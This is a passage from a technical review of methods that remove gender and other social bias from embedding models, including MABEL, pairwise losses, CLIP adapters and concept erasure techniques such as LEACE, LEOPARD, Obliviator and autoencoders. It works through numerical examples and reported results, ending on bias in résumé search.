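FairFil's contrastive loss rewards matching a sentence with its own gender-swapped copy. MABEL (He et al., 2022) starts from pairs of different sentences in which the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is performing". The researchers took these entailment pairs from two public datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and kept those with at least one gendered word. They then swapped the gendered words in both sentences to make a second pair, which in this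 example is about a woman.

MABEL trains all of BERT's parameters on the sum of three losses:

- The contrastive loss asks the encoder to pick out each premise's hypothesis from all the hypotheses in the batch, original and swapped. It compares them by cosine similarity, whereas FairFil trains a separate network to score the pairs.
- The alignment loss is the squared difference between the similarity within the original pair and the similarity within the swapped pair. If the two sentences about the man have a similarity of 0.8 and the two about the woman 0.6, the loss is 0.2² = 0.04.
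- The word-prediction loss is the masked-word task from BERT's own pretraining.

He and colleagues expected the contrastive loss to bring similar sentences about men and women closer together, but their formula does this only in some cases. It counts "A woman is performing" as a wrong answer for the premise about the man, which trains the encoder to separate the two. If the hypothesis is "Someone is performing", the premises about the man and the woman have the same right answer, and the loss draws them together.

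The alignment loss only requires "A man is operating on a patient" and "A woman is operating on a patient" to be equally similar to "A surgeon is at work", which is close to what SEAT measures. It doesn't require the encoder to remove gender information, so a probe might still recover gender from the embeddings.

### MABEL's results

StereoSet also has a combined score, calculated from the language modelling score and the stereotype score s:

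combined score = language modelling score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

BERT's ICAT score on StereoSet, which combines language modelling ability with lack of preference for stereotypes, is 84.17 × 39.72 / 50 = 66.86. MABEL scores 73.07, the highest of the methods that He and colleagues compared. FairFil scores only 44.01 because its language modelling score fell sharply.

| Measure | BERT | MABEL |
|---|---|---|
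| StereoSet, language modelling score | 84.17 | 84.80 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | 60.28 | 56.92 |
| StereoSet, combined score | 66.86 | 73.07 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 57.25 | 50.76 |
| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral (ideal 1) | 0.879 | 0.977 |
| WinoBias, type 1 gap (points) | 32.79 | 23.73 |
| Bias in Bios, accuracy (%) | 84.14 | 84.85 |
| GLUE average | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The WinoBias result is encouraging because the gap narrowed mostly through higher scores on sentences that contradict a stereotype. On type 1 sentences of this kind, the F1 score rose from 53.96 to 61.21, while on those that match a stereotype it fell only from 86.57 to 84.93. MABEL made much less difference to the gaps on Bias in Bios.

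He et al. also removed parts of the method and changed the training data. The baseline for these experiments is a version that scored 74.0, not the three-run average of 73.07.

| Version | StereoSet combined score | Bias-NLI, fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.0 | 0.983 |
| Without word prediction | 54.6 | 0.976 |
| Without contrastive loss | 72.6 | 0.884 |
| Without alignment loss | 72.6 | 0.890 |
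| Entailment pairs from MNLI only | 76.1 | 0.927 |
| Entailment pairs from SNLI only | 69.1 | 0.973 |
| Contradicting pairs from SNLI | 64.6 | 0.723 |
| Single unlabelled sentences | 67.0 | 0.809 |

MABEL's alignment and contrastive losses are equally necessary for its strong performance on Bias-NLI. Training on inference data is not enough, since a version without the alignment loss trains on the same pairs and scores 0.890, barely above BERT's 0.879.

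On StereoSet, the choice of training text matters more than either of these losses. Training on MNLI, which covers many genres, scored 7 points higher than training on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. On CrowS-Pairs, SNLI did better. The model in the last row was trained on the text collections that Cheng and colleagues used for FairFil, and it scored about the same on StereoSet as untreated BERT. Labelled sentence pairs therefore seem important to MABEL's advantage.

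*TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of training to race and religion. It trained the encoder to place each stereotyped sentence from CrowS-Pairs close to its counterpart about another group and far from a sentence, written by a language model, that reinforces the stereotype. The paper reports a combined StereoSet score of 72.05 for BERT with this method and 73.07 for MABEL, but these are not comparable because the first averages stereotype scores for gender, race and religion and the second covers only gender. Calculated for gender alone, TriCon-Fair's combined score is about 73.5. Its small lead over MABEL is doubtful, however, because the paper gives two different language modelling scores for the full method, 82.89 and 84.17.

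Other researchers apply contrastive training directly to the final task. *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Shand and colleagues, 2022) aims for equalised odds, meaning that among texts with the same correct label, the classifier's predictions do not depend on the group.

### The pairwise loss

Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, used a much simpler loss. For a sentence S and its counterfactual copy S′, it is the distance between their embeddings:

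L = ‖E(S) − E(S′)‖

This loss directly penalises any difference between the two embeddings, unlike FairFil's contrastive loss. Kenneweg and colleagues applied it using 11 gendered word pairs and 20,000 sentences from news articles.

On its own, this loss would ruin the encoder, because it would be zero if every sentence had the same embedding. Shrinking all the embeddings would also reduce it. Suppose the "he" sentence has the embedding (7, 1) and the "she" sentence (1, −7), so the distance between them is 10. Dividing every embedding by 100 cuts the distance to 0.1 but leaves all the angles, and so the cosine similarities, unchanged. InfoNCE avoids identical embeddings because they would make it impossible to pick out the right partner. The pairwise loss has no wrong partners, despite the word "contrastive" in the paper's title, so it needs a second objective. Kenneweg and colleagues alternated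 it with masked-word prediction for 400,000 steps, with training on a task, or with one followed by the other.

To test the results, they put occupations into neutral sentences, froze the encoder and trained a small network, or probe, to predict people's ratings of how male or female each occupation is. The table shows the probe's mean squared error without any fine-tuning. A higher error means the embedding reveals less about the stereotype. Always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.0197.

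| Encoder | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0047 | 0.0018 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.0046 | 0.0020 |
| INLP | 0.0157 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise loss with word prediction | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| Always predicting the average | 0.0197 | 0.0197 |

Sent-Debias made almost no difference. INLP, which removes the directions a linear classifier uses, removed most of the stereotype that the linear probe could detect but hardly any of what the nonlinear probe could detect. The pairwise loss reduced what both probes could detect. Relative to the last row, the nonlinear probe explained about 91% of the variation in the ratings with BERT's original embeddings and about 19% after the pairwise training.

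The pairwise result needs a control, however, because the loss rewards small embeddings, and a probe trained at a fixed learning rate, as this one was, learns more slowly from small inputs. The paper also doesn't specify which BERT vector serves as the sentence embedding. If it is the CLS vector, masked-word prediction does little to protect it from collapse, because the prediction head takes the masked tokens' vectors as input. Some of the increase in error could then come from a partial collapse of the embeddings. A probe for something unrelated to gender, such as sentence topic, would show whether the embeddings had kept their other information.

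The fine-tuned versions partly address this concern, since the task requires a usable sentence embedding. With the pairwise loss in both stages, the nonlinear probe's error was 0.0131 after CoLA, 0.0086 after SST-2 and 0.0191 after QNLI, compared with 0.0032, 0.0026 and 0.0070 for ordinary BERT. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. But each of the three tasks has only two possible answers, so an encoder could solve them while losing much of its other information. Adding the loss only during fine-tuning had little effect, and the probe's error even fell slightly on QNLI. Kenneweg and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably erase all gender information.

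### Frozen encoders for images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. It can classify a photo without further training by comparing the photo's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". The encoders also learn shortcuts, such as using a watery background to recognise waterbirds. The usual measure of this problem is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut.

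*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) describes an adapter, a two-layer network that turns a frozen embedding into a new one. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of images that CLIP misclassifies towards those of correctly classified images of the same class, and pushes them away from those of the most similar images of other classes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with land and water backgrounds, the adapter raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 83.7% with one version of CLIP and lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.4%. The training needed no background labels, but Zhang and Ré used such labels on separate data to choose the settings.

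Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) reduced the adapter to a single linear map in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. Their main test was UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The training images contain two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. City cars usually appear in a city with an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars in a rural setting with an object such as a cow.

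In CLIP's embedding space, two images of the same class with the same background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing the class instead lowers it to 0.584, so the background matters almost as much as the class. This suggests a way to find shortcuts, such as the background, without knowing in advance what they are. If two images of different classes have unusually similar embeddings, they probably share a shortcut. Of 16 million pairs of images from different classes, 18.1% shared at least one shortcut, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

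The method selects these pairs, along with pairs from the same class that are unusually dissimilar. It then trains a matrix W, which multiplies every embedding, on two losses:

- push: the average of max(0, s − a) over the similar pairs from different classes
- pull: the average of max(0, b − s) over the dissimilar pairs from the same class

Here s is the pair's cosine similarity after multiplication by W, and a and b are fixed margins. If a is 0.4, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the push average, and a pair below 0.4 adds nothing. W starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. It has about 590,000 entries, compared with roughly 300 million parameters in the encoder.

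Both losses are necessary. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with the full method, 48.39% without the pull loss, and 6.45% without the push loss.

### The UrbanCars comparison

The main competitor was *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to train without images. Given the class names, a language model lists likely shortcuts and writes descriptions of scenes that combine each class with each shortcut. PRISM then learns a projection that brings together descriptions of the same class with different shortcuts and separates descriptions of different classes with the same shortcut.

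Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each method's output. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on images where both shortcuts point to the wrong class, such as a city car on a farm with a cow.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.71 |
| PRISM | 3.23 |
| PRISM, told the true shortcuts | 17.74 |
| New linear map | 81.18 |

The first three methods' scores are consistent with 24, 2 and 11 correct answers on a group of 62 test images. Guessing would get about half right, so with PRISM the classifier relied almost completely on the shortcuts. The new map also raised overall accuracy to 90.59%. Accuracy without debiasing was probably 83.87%, as the paper's appendix reports, because that figure agrees with the differences quoted in the text. The main table gives 81.18%.

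PRISM failed partly because the second object in UrbanCars is an artificial addition that a language model is unlikely to guess. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts helped, but not enough. Mertia and colleagues suggest this is because the two shortcuts overlap in the embedding space. The directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other, which the classifier can still use.

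The comparison favours the new map in one respect, because it learns from the labelled training images, which PRISM's projection never uses. The advantage was also smaller with other encoders. On DINOv3, a newer image encoder, the map raised worst-group accuracy only from 80.65% without debiasing to 83.87%.

The shortcuts in UrbanCars are backgrounds and objects, not social groups. The paper comes closest to testing social bias on BFFHQ, a dataset of faces in which the task is to classify age and the shortcut is demographic. When 0.5% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 78.00% to 84.00%, close to PRISM's 83.20%.

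It is unclear whether the method would work on text such as biographies. The biographies of a nurse and a surgeon may be similar because both people are women, but also because both work in a hospital, in which case pushing them apart would have little to do with gender.

### Social attributes in CLIP

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a non-contrastive method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), on social attributes. SPD uses INLP to find several directions that predict gender, race or age, removes them, and then gives all embeddings the same neutral value along those directions.

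They compared it with an earlier method, SFID, which replaces the 100 of 512 coordinates most useful for predicting the attribute. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could still predict each attribute from the embeddings of face photos after each method was used to remove that attribute.

| Attribute | Original (%) | SFID (%) | SPD, 1 direction (%) | SPD, 5 directions (%) | SPD, 10 directions (%) | Guessing (%) |
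|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

Removing a single direction, as many earlier methods do, had almost no effect. Removing ten damaged other information; for age, it lowered the accuracy of the gender probe from 94.7% to 55.5%. The researchers chose five for their remaining tests.

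Those tests showed smaller gains. When CLIP classified photos of people into 52 occupations, the gap between groups fell from 11.60 to 9.94 with one version of the model, and SFID's result was similar (10.15). Each figure is uncertain by about 0.8 or more, so the data do not show which method is better. The scale of the gap is also unclear, because the printed formula averages differences in how often the model predicts each occupation for two groups, and that average cannot exceed 3.85 percentage points with 52 occupations. The figures may instead compare accuracy within each occupation.

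SANER (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the method most similar to a fair filter. It is a two-layer network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder. The researchers took image captions such as "A woman is eating salad", made a neutral version ("A person is eating salad") and a version for each gender, and trained the network to make the neutral caption equally similar to the two gendered ones. A second loss keeps the embeddings of the original captions as they were. SANER uses a contrastive loss only to keep captions matched to their images.

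This design addresses a weakness of Sent-Debias and FairFil, which remove gender even when the text specifies it. Hirota and colleagues used SANER's text encoder in an image generator and asked for female professionals, such as "a female doctor". Every image showed a woman, as with the original encoder, but only 58% did after a projection method had removed the gender directions. SANER also made image searches for occupations more balanced, reducing the skew score from 33.7 to 14.5. This corresponds to the more common gender's share of the results falling from about 70% to about 58%.

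### Cost, access and what must be known in advance

| Method | What it trains | Access needed | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABEL | The whole encoder | Parameters | Gendered word pairs, entailment pairs |
| Pairwise loss | The whole encoder | Parameters | Gendered word pairs |
| PRISM | A projection | Embeddings | Class names |
| New linear map | One matrix | Embeddings | The class of each training item |
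| SPD | A few directions | Embeddings | The group of each training item |

The expense of training is a weaker reason to freeze the encoder than it was in 2020. Liang and colleagues justified post-hoc debiasing on the grounds that retraining BERT from scratch is expensive, but MABEL starts from pretrained BERT and trains in less than 8 hours on one GPU. A larger encoder would take longer. Freezing the encoder still avoids re-embedding every stored document, because a company can apply a debiasing matrix to the embeddings it already has.

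Access matters more, because a customer who gets embeddings through an interface cannot use MABEL or the pairwise loss. The methods for frozen encoders remain available, but each needs other information. The new linear map works without anyone naming the bias, but it needs a task with labelled classes, so it would not suit a general search engine. SPD needs no task but requires data on people's gender, race or age. FairFil's main practical advantage is that word pairs are easier to obtain than labelled classes or demographic data, although they only cover groups that a text names explicitly.

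A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no new contrastive filter for social bias on a frozen text-only encoder, though some recent work comes close. *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (2026) trains a small contrastive module on frozen text embeddings to make them more useful for evaluation tasks rather than to remove social bias. *Acmite* (2026) uses mutual information to reduce gender bias in a frozen language model that generates text. It requires access to the model because it trains a small update to the model's parameters, which it switches on only for inputs that resemble known stereotypes. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) works with ready-made text embeddings but uses adversarial training. Removing explicit gender information from the text beforehand led to fairer results.

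## Removing an attribute so that no classifier can recover it (2020–2026)

Contrastive methods usually bring the embeddings of different groups closer together, but a probe can often still tell the groups apart. Concept erasure is stricter. It aims to modify the embeddings so that a probe trained to predict the attribute from them does no better than always guessing the larger group. In Bias in Bios, 53.7% of the biographies are about men, so the goal is to reduce a gender probe's accuracy to 53.7%. On unmodified BERT embeddings, probes reach 99.4%.

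Replacing every embedding with zeros would prevent any classifier from recovering the attribute, so researchers also measure how much useful information remains. On Bias in Bios, they train a second probe to predict people's professions.

### Removing one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes from the embeddings the directions the classifier uses. If the attribute has two groups, each round removes one direction, defined by the classifier's weights. Multiplying the projection matrices from all rounds gives a single matrix, which the user applies to every new embedding.

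One round is usually not enough, because a classifier's weights need not point along the difference between the groups. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and women's embeddings differ from men's by (2, 0) on average. If the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, the classifier can use the second to cancel some of the variation in the first, and its weights might point along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction takes away (1.28, −0.96) of the average difference and leaves (0.72, 0.96), which the next classifier can use. A second round would reduce these two-dimensional embeddings to zero. With more dimensions this takes more rounds, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shrinks the embeddings, and that enough projections reduce them all to zero.

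Removing the average difference works in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this "mean projection" with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. Both gave similar protection against linear classifiers, and the single projection changed the words' nearest neighbours less. But INLP got better WEAT scores, so two methods can protect similarly against linear classifiers and still differ in the strength of the associations that remain.

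### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the smallest change that protects against every linear classifier. The protection holds exactly when the covariance between the embedding and the attribute is zero. For two groups, this means that both have the same average embedding. The formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embedding's numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average and then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that all directions vary equally and independently. P picks out the part that covaries with the attribute. The last factor undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts what remains from the original embedding.

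LEACE requires only averages and covariances from a labelled sample, with no iterative training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for an attribute with two groups. LEACE can be applied to a new sentence without a group label.

A variant called Oracle LEACE does use each item's group label. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that this variant can make the attribute easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. For example, suppose each embedding is a single whole number, and the averages are 2.3 for women and 2.6 for men. Subtracting each group's average makes both averages zero, but every woman's number now ends in a different decimal from every man's, so a nonlinear classifier can use the decimals to tell the groups apart.

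### What a nonlinear probe can still find

Ordinary LEACE can also leave an attribute fully recoverable. Suppose the embeddings of four people are:

| Person | Embedding | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Woman B | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Man A | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Man B | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) |

The average is (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, so LEACE removes the first number. Both averages are now (0, 0), and a logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But a probe that squares the second number gets 1 for both women and 9 for both men, which identifies everyone's gender. A small neural network can easily learn such a rule.

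Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers the losses they usually minimise in training, not their accuracy. A rule that labels everyone above 2 a man and everyone else a woman still gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks people.

Nonlinear probes can also recover what linear erasure hides in real embeddings, as Kenneweg and colleagues' test of INLP on BERT showed.

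### Keeping information about the task

Linear erasure can also remove information that a task needs. If most professors in a dataset are men, the direction that separates men from women also partly separates professors from other people. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with a method that later papers call SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it reduces the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute to zero, but it also keeps their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it picks the one that changes the embeddings least.

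Suppose gender covaries only with the first number of an embedding (x₁, x₂), while profession covaries equally with both. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, x₂), which loses half of the embedding's covariance with profession. SPLINCE instead outputs (x₂, x₂), which does not covary with gender and covaries with profession as before.

The two outputs contain the same information, since both retain only x₂. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a new linear classifier trained on either output without a penalty on large weights will make the same predictions. SPLINCE can help when there is such a penalty, because the classifier needs smaller weights to use information that appears twice. It can also help when nobody retrains the classifier.

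Their experiments support this. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in samples where the link between gender and being a professor varied in strength, applied each projection, and retrained the classifier with a penalty. When the link was strong, the classifier was more accurate after SPLINCE than after LEACE. They also projected the last layer of Llama language models without retraining. In the original Llama 3 8B, a one-point increase in a word's factual gender score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress", multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. The figure was 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE, while both nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes. However, SPLINCE is a linear method, so a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute.

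### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to make the groups' entire distributions match, not just their averages. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

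In the example with four people, LEACE left the women at 1 and −1 and the men at 3 and −3. If each position stands for half of a large group and σ² is 2, the average similarity is 0.68 among women, 0.50 among men and 0.19 between women and men. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.80, even though both groups have an average position of 0.

LEOPARD uses gradient descent to find a projection that makes MMD small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the attribute but also more of the other information. LEOPARD works better when LEACE removes the linear part first. A projection can only drop directions, so in the example LEOPARD would have to delete the second number too, along with whatever its sign encodes.

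*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with small neural networks. Its method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared strengths of all relationships between smooth functions of the embedding and smooth functions of the attribute. In the example, the square of the embedding is a function whose output correlates with the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and attribute are independent.

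Each iteration of Obliviator has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC with the original embedding and with the previous iteration's output high. If task labels are available, the loss rewards dependence on them as well.
2. Find functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute but align well with the information to be kept. Their values are the input to the next iteration.

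A single network trained without the second step did not fully erase gender information, and some probes failed to detect what remained. With a network of four hidden layers, neural probes were at chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural probes reached about the same accuracy after the researchers reduced the output's dimensions, which showed that the original output had contained gender information in a form the neural probes had trouble learning.

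### Rebuilding the embedding from an erased code

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Their encoder turns an embedding x into a code z of 512 numbers. The decoder receives z together with the group label c and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

L = average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

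The reconstruction term rewards the code for keeping information, and the HSIC term penalises any dependence on the group. The decoder gets the group label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. In the four-person example, the code could be just the sign of the second number. The decoder can then rebuild (1, 1) from "woman" and a plus sign, and (−1, −3) from "man" and a minus sign. Half the women and half the men have a plus sign, so the code contains no information about gender, yet it keeps the information that LEOPARD would have to delete.

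Training requires the gender of each person in the sample but no profession labels. Afterwards the user keeps only the encoder, which doesn't need gender labels.

### Results on frozen BERT embeddings

The table shows results on Bias in Bios with BERT frozen. Always guessing the most common profession, professor, would be right about 30% of the time.

| Method | Profession labels used for erasure | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
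|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4 | 80.5 |
| Obliviator | No | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator | Yes | about 56 | about 61 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | No | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Autoencoder | No | about 56 | about 74 |

The autoencoder loses about 6.5 points of profession accuracy, much less than the other methods, and its error rate rises from 19.5% to about 26%. The LEOPARD row is only roughly comparable because it comes from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who used their own data split and smaller probes. Simai and colleagues ran the other comparisons with one set of probes. They trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than a typical run.

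Other kinds of classifier, given the autoencoder's codes, predicted gender on Bias in Bios with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, close to the 53.7% from guessing. The ranking of methods was similar with embeddings from larger models. With DeepSeek-7B embeddings, the autoencoder lowered profession accuracy from 84.8% to 76.3%, and gender accuracy was about 57%.

A direct statistical test on another dataset detected some remaining dependence between code and label. The data were tweets labelled by dialect, African-American English or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race. The test used a threshold that would wrongly reject independence in about one sample out of 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it never rejected independence. With 5,000, it did so in 10 of 20 samples in one version of the dataset and 13 of 20 in the other. An attacker with enough labelled data might therefore learn something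 that the probes missed.

### Why complete erasure has a cost

If gender and profession are correlated, no method can remove all information about one and keep all information about the other. Suppose a dataset has 10 nurses, nine of them women, and 10 surgeons, nine of them men. If the embeddings are fully independent of gender, any classifier that uses only them will, on average, label the same share q of women and men as nurses. Since 90% of the women are nurses, at least 0.9 − q of the women get the wrong label. Since 10% of the men are nurses, at least q − 0.1 of the men do. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so the classifier mislabels at least 40% of the people on average, however good the original embeddings were.

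Akbari and colleagues measured this loss by varying how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked in a sample of tweets. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. They applied Obliviator, without sentiment labels, until probes predicted the dialect with only 55% accuracy. The last column of the table shows what the argument about nurses and surgeons implies for each version, assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

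| Skew | Sentiment accuracy before (%) | Sentiment accuracy after (%) | Highest possible with complete erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 100 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 | 90 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 | 80 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 | 70 |

Erasure cost almost nothing when dialect and sentiment were unrelated and nearly 15 points when they were closely linked.

Some of the accuracy loss in published results is avoidable. On the same BERT embeddings and at about the same gender accuracy, the autoencoder kept 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator without profession labels, so at least that much of Obliviator's loss came from the method. Akbari and colleagues also found only a mild loss with DeepSeek embeddings when they used profession labels. They concluded that the trade-off may reflect how a particular model stores information more than a real link between gender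 and profession. That link still sets a minimum loss, but for Bias in Bios the minimum may be well below the losses measured so far.

The correlation between gender and profession also limits the autoencoder's theoretical guarantee. Simai and colleagues assume that an embedding is determined by the group and "everything else", and that these are independent. Under this assumption, they prove that if the decoder rebuilds every embedding exactly and the code is independent of the group, no other code independent of the group can contain more information about the embedding. In biographies, "everything else" includes a person's profession, which is not independent of gender, so the assumption fails on their main dataset.

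The proof also assumes that the attribute has been removed, and establishes that nothing else is lost. Whether training makes the code independent of the attribute is an empirical question, and the researchers state that this is not guaranteed.

A simulation suggests that when the assumption fails, the method still hides the group but loses information related to it. Simai and colleagues generated data from three hidden factors and gradually tied one of them to the group. Probes on the code never predicted the group better than chance. The two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, but the third became less recoverable as its tie to the group strengthened.

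### Erasure and fair decisions

Erasing an attribute from a frozen encoder's embeddings can reduce unequal treatment. On Bias in Bios, Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator lowered the root mean square gap between men and women from 15.7 to 4.6 points for BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 for DeepSeek. In He and colleagues' test on a frozen BERT, FairFil slightly increased the gap.

Part of such an improvement may reflect a worse classifier, since one that recognises fewer people of either gender has less room for a gap. When Saillenfest and Lemberger applied LEOPARD at a milder setting, keeping 350 dimensions, the gap fell from 15.6 to 10.4 points, but profession accuracy also fell, from 79.5% to 72.7%.

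Erasure can also create a gap. Take the 20 nurses and surgeons again, and suppose the first number of each embedding is 4 for women and 0 for men, while the second is 5 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. A classifier could use the second number alone and treat men and women identically. The average embedding is (4, 4.5) for women and (0, 0.5) for men, so linear erasure removes the direction (4, 4). All that remains is the second number minus the first:

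| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 5 |
| Surgeon | −4 | 0 |

The average is now 0.5 for both genders, as the guarantee requires. But within each profession, the men's values are 4 higher than the women's. A cutoff of 0.5 still separates nurses from surgeons, but female nurses and male surgeons are so close to it that a little noise would put many of them on the wrong side.

Nonlinear methods can't avoid this conflict. When two professions have different shares of women, an embedding that is fully independent of gender overall can also be independent of gender within each profession only if it contains no information about the profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each class of a task, such as surgeons. Simai and colleagues caution that concept erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

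### How FairFil differs

FairFil's regulariser resembles the independence term in the autoencoder, but it penalises dependence on the embedding of a sensitive attribute word rather than on the group label. A label of each person's gender also reflects gender cues in first names, writing style and profession.

FairFil may reduce accuracy less, because its training doesn't directly push it to remove information about professions that correlate with gender. For the same reason, we can't expect it to prevent a probe trained on biographies from recovering gender from its output.

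The two methods also preserve information differently. FairFil's contrastive term can reward the filter for keeping gender, which conflicts with the goal of removing it. The autoencoder avoids this conflict by giving the decoder the group label.

The evidence for FairFil comes mostly from SEAT, but gender can be fully recoverable from embeddings that get a perfect SEAT score. Suppose the career sentences have the embedding (1, 0) and the family sentences (−1, 0). Two sentences about women have the embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 1), and two about men have (1, −1) and (2, −1). The cosine similarities to the career sentences are 0.71 and 0.89 for both the women and the men, so the effect size is 0. But the second number is positive for women and negative for men, so even a linear probe would recover the gender of every sentence. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this happens in practice with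 debiased word vectors.

The reverse inference is safer, because if embeddings were fully independent of gender, their similarities to career sentences would have the same distribution for men and women, and SEAT scores would differ from zero only by chance. But that independence would hold only for text like the erasure method's training data, and a network trained on biographies might not erase gender from a template such as "This is Amy". The three papers on LEOPARD, Obliviator and the autoencoder do not compare against FairFil, so they do not measure how much gender a nonlinear probe could recover from FairFil's output.

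## Bias in the embedding models now used for search and hiring (2024–2026)

Companies that need text embeddings now mostly use models built for that purpose, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large or the open E5 family. A search engine can rank documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. When job candidates are ranked this way, with no classifier in between, a small change in similarity can move a person up or down the list.

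The associations known from BERT also occur in these models, but not uniformly. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine commercial and open models placed occupation names closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy". Caring and household jobs such as nurse were generally closer to the female words, and leadership jobs such as captain to the male ones. However, OpenAI's older ada-002 model placed "CEO" closer to the female words. Results also varied with the gendered word pair used. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman" but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

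The differences in similarity spanned about 0.04 in Voyage AI's model and 0.7 in the open model msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5. Models differ in how widely their cosine similarities spread, so the second model isn't necessarily 17 times as biased. SEAT's effect size corrects for this spread by dividing by a standard deviation, but these scores do not.

### Ranking job candidates

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four embedding models in résumé search: two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. The researchers added first names typical of Black or white women or men to otherwise identical résumés, then used each model to rank the résumés by their similarity to real job postings.

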